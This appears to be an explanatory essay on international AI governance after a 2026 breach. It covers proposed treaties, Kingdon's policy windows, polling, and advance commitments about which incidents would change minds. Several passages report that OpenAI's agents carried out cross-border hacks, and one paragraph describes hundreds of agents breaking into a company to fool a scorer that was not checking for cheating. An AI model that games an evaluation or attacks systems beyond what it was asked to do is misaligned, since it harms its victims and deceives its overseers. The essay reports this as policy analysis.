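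On November 30, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Britain will promote it as president of the G20 in 2027. Burnham warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. The events of 2026 probably influenced the compact's section on incidents, but Burnham could have made the general argument without them. He indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI law, although a parliamentary committee had asked for such a law in September. An international proposal can therefore delay national rules as well as strengthen them.

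### Did anyone change their mind?

Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, is the most prominent person whose position seems to have changed. Axios described him as a leading proponent of faster AI development who was rattled by the breach. He said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and that it had forced OpenAI to pause some of its training. He later said the world might have to pace AI development to give society time to protect itself.

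It is unclear how much the breach changed Altman's views. In 2023, he had asked the US Senate for an agency to license powerful AI models, so the idea of limits wasn't new to him. OpenAI also had a reason to look responsible after the breach. But pausing training costs money, so it is better evidence of a real change than a speech.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog thezvi, wrote that before the breach he thought it was too early to force companies to slow down, though he wanted governments to prepare to do so. Afterwards, he thought OpenAI in particular might have to stop and fix severe problems with its models. He was already very worried about AI, so his change of view is weak evidence of how an opponent of international rules would react.

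Others accepted that the attack had happened but were unmoved. After Casey Newton, who writes Platformer, posted on the social network Bluesky about the behaviour of OpenAI's agents, some people replied that software has no intentions, so there was nothing to fear. One blamed training data full of hacker stories and science fiction. Newton answered that a company under attack wouldn't care whether the attacker was sentient or where it got the idea. The arguments made against his post let people accept the facts without changing their opinions, but even if both were true, another attack would be no less likely.

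Polls don't show whether the breach changed the wider public's views. The Associated Press and the research centre NORC found in October 2026 that most American adults thought AI was developing too fast, but many people already thought so before July. An earlier rise in concern followed the arrival of ChatGPT rather than an accident. According to the Pew Research Center, the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2023, and was 50% in 2025.

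A small effect would also be hard to detect. If two polls each have 1,000 respondents and about half give a certain answer, the difference between the polls has a margin of error of about 4.4 percentage points, so a real change of three points could easily go unnoticed. Even a large rise in concern wouldn't show which remedy people wanted. Angry voters might blame OpenAI, AI in general, China, or the safeguards that hindered Hugging Face.

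### Policy windows

In a 1984 book, *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, the political scientist John Kingdon explained why governments suddenly act on problems they have ignored for years. He described three streams that usually flow separately:

- Problems: officials notice that something is wrong, often because of a crisis.
- Policies: specialists develop proposals, sometimes years before anyone wants them.
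- Politics: elections, public moods and interest groups determine what leaders can support.

A *policy window* opens when the streams come together, and people try to push their proposals through before it closes. They have often settled on a proposal before the problem arises. A campaigner who has wanted open models for years, for example, will see a cyberattack as a reason to have more of them.

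The breach opened such a window, and the people with proposals ready moved first. Nvidia announced its alliance six days after OpenAI's admission, building on existing work by the Linux Foundation, an organization that supports open-source software. The attorneys general could use their existing legal powers. Supporters of international rules had no treaty ready for governments to sign, and the employees admitted in their letter that the tools for pacing AI didn't yet exist. The White House also opposed global governance of AI.

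Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to draft treaties before the next crisis. Their main example is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, an agreement to phase down certain gases used in refrigerators and air conditioners. Negotiators could finish quickly once enough countries were willing to adopt it, because an American-led draft had already existed for years. Large chemical companies also had substitutes to sell, which helped. AI companies have no equally profitable substitute for more capable AI.

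A ready-made AI treaty would need a fixed core that sets out its purpose, the main obligations and how countries would check compliance. Other parts would be separate modules, so that governments could use one set after a financial crash and another after an attack with a biological weapon. Governments would also agree on *red lines* (risks or events they consider unacceptable) and on the consequences of crossing them. Some measures wouldn't need a treaty. For example, the Financial Stability Board could extend its crisis arrangements to financial shocks caused by AI.

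Preparation should appeal to some people who fear concentrated power. Luke Drago of the AI company Thinking Machines signed the pacing letter even though he thinks many proposals for a slowdown would put control of AI in a few hands. He argued that inventing a mechanism during a crisis is a sure way to get a bad one. If governments draft the treaty before a crisis, critics have time to find its dangerous powers and ask for limits, such as an expiry date.

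A draft treaty mainly saves time, and Wilkinson and colleagues accept that its use would still depend on political will. An automatic trigger with a 2% chance of a false alarm each year has about an 18% chance of at least one within ten years. Whoever decides whether the trigger's conditions are met would also hold considerable power, so a dispute about the treaty could turn into one about the trigger.

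OpenAI had already said in its safety framework that it would "halt further development" if a model reached a critical level of hacking ability, until it had specified adequate safeguards. Platformer reported that AI safety experts thought the model behind the breach had reached that level. But the framework's definition of that level required attacks on "many hardened real-world critical systems", and it isn't obvious that the agents' targets qualified. OpenAI didn't answer when Platformer asked. It did pause some training, but it's unclear from the framework alone whether it had to.

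### Saying in advance what would change your mind

Supporters and opponents of international AI rules could each say now which incident would change their view. An opponent might write:

> I will support international inspections of the most advanced AI companies if, before 2030, an AI agent that nobody told to attack anyone kills more than 50 people across at least two countries. This applies only if the developer was obeying its own country's safety laws and investigators from both the United States and China confirm these facts.

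This statement makes an incident harder to explain away because it names the evidence, the deadline and the remedy. Its condition about safety laws tests the containment premise. The supporter should write a matching statement, such as a promise to stop asking for inspections if advanced agents run under independent monitoring until 2030 without a serious loss of control.

To be consistent, people who say an incident would raise their estimate must also lower it if the incident doesn't happen. Suppose an opponent thinks there is a 20% chance that the world needs international AI rules. They give the incident a 10% chance of happening by 2030 and say it would raise their estimate to 80%. If it doesn't happen by then, they should lower their estimate to about 13%. A supporter who starts at 90%, gives the incident a 50% chance and says it would raise their estimate to 98% should drop to 82%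 without it. Supporters who ask opponents to name a decisive incident should therefore expect to lose some confidence themselves if that incident doesn't happen.

The weaknesses are serious. The opponent's statement doesn't cover an incident that kills 49 people, or one that kills nobody but shuts down a continent's banks. Before July 2026, few people would have thought to list an incident in which hundreds of agents hacked a company to fool a scorer that wasn't checking for cheating. People are also poor judges of how they will react, and a politician can break the promise or lose office. A government may also have reason to stay silent, because announcing how much harm it would tolerate would show rivals what they can get away with.

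Smaller promises may work better. An opponent who won't promise to support a treaty might still agree that after three confirmed cross-border break-ins, companies should have to share their logs with the victim's government. If both sides had agreed to that before July, the Medicare breach and a few others might already have tested that promise.

Someone who fears concentrated power may already accept that AI could cause a disaster, and a worse incident would only make them fear emergency powers more. It would be more useful to ask them which treaty they could accept if the disaster happened than which incident would change their mind. They might want the treaty to expire after two years, to give inspectors no power to stop research themselves, or to let courts overrule the enforcement body. The treaty's supporters could then say which of these limits they would accept, and both sides could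 start negotiating without waiting for an incident.
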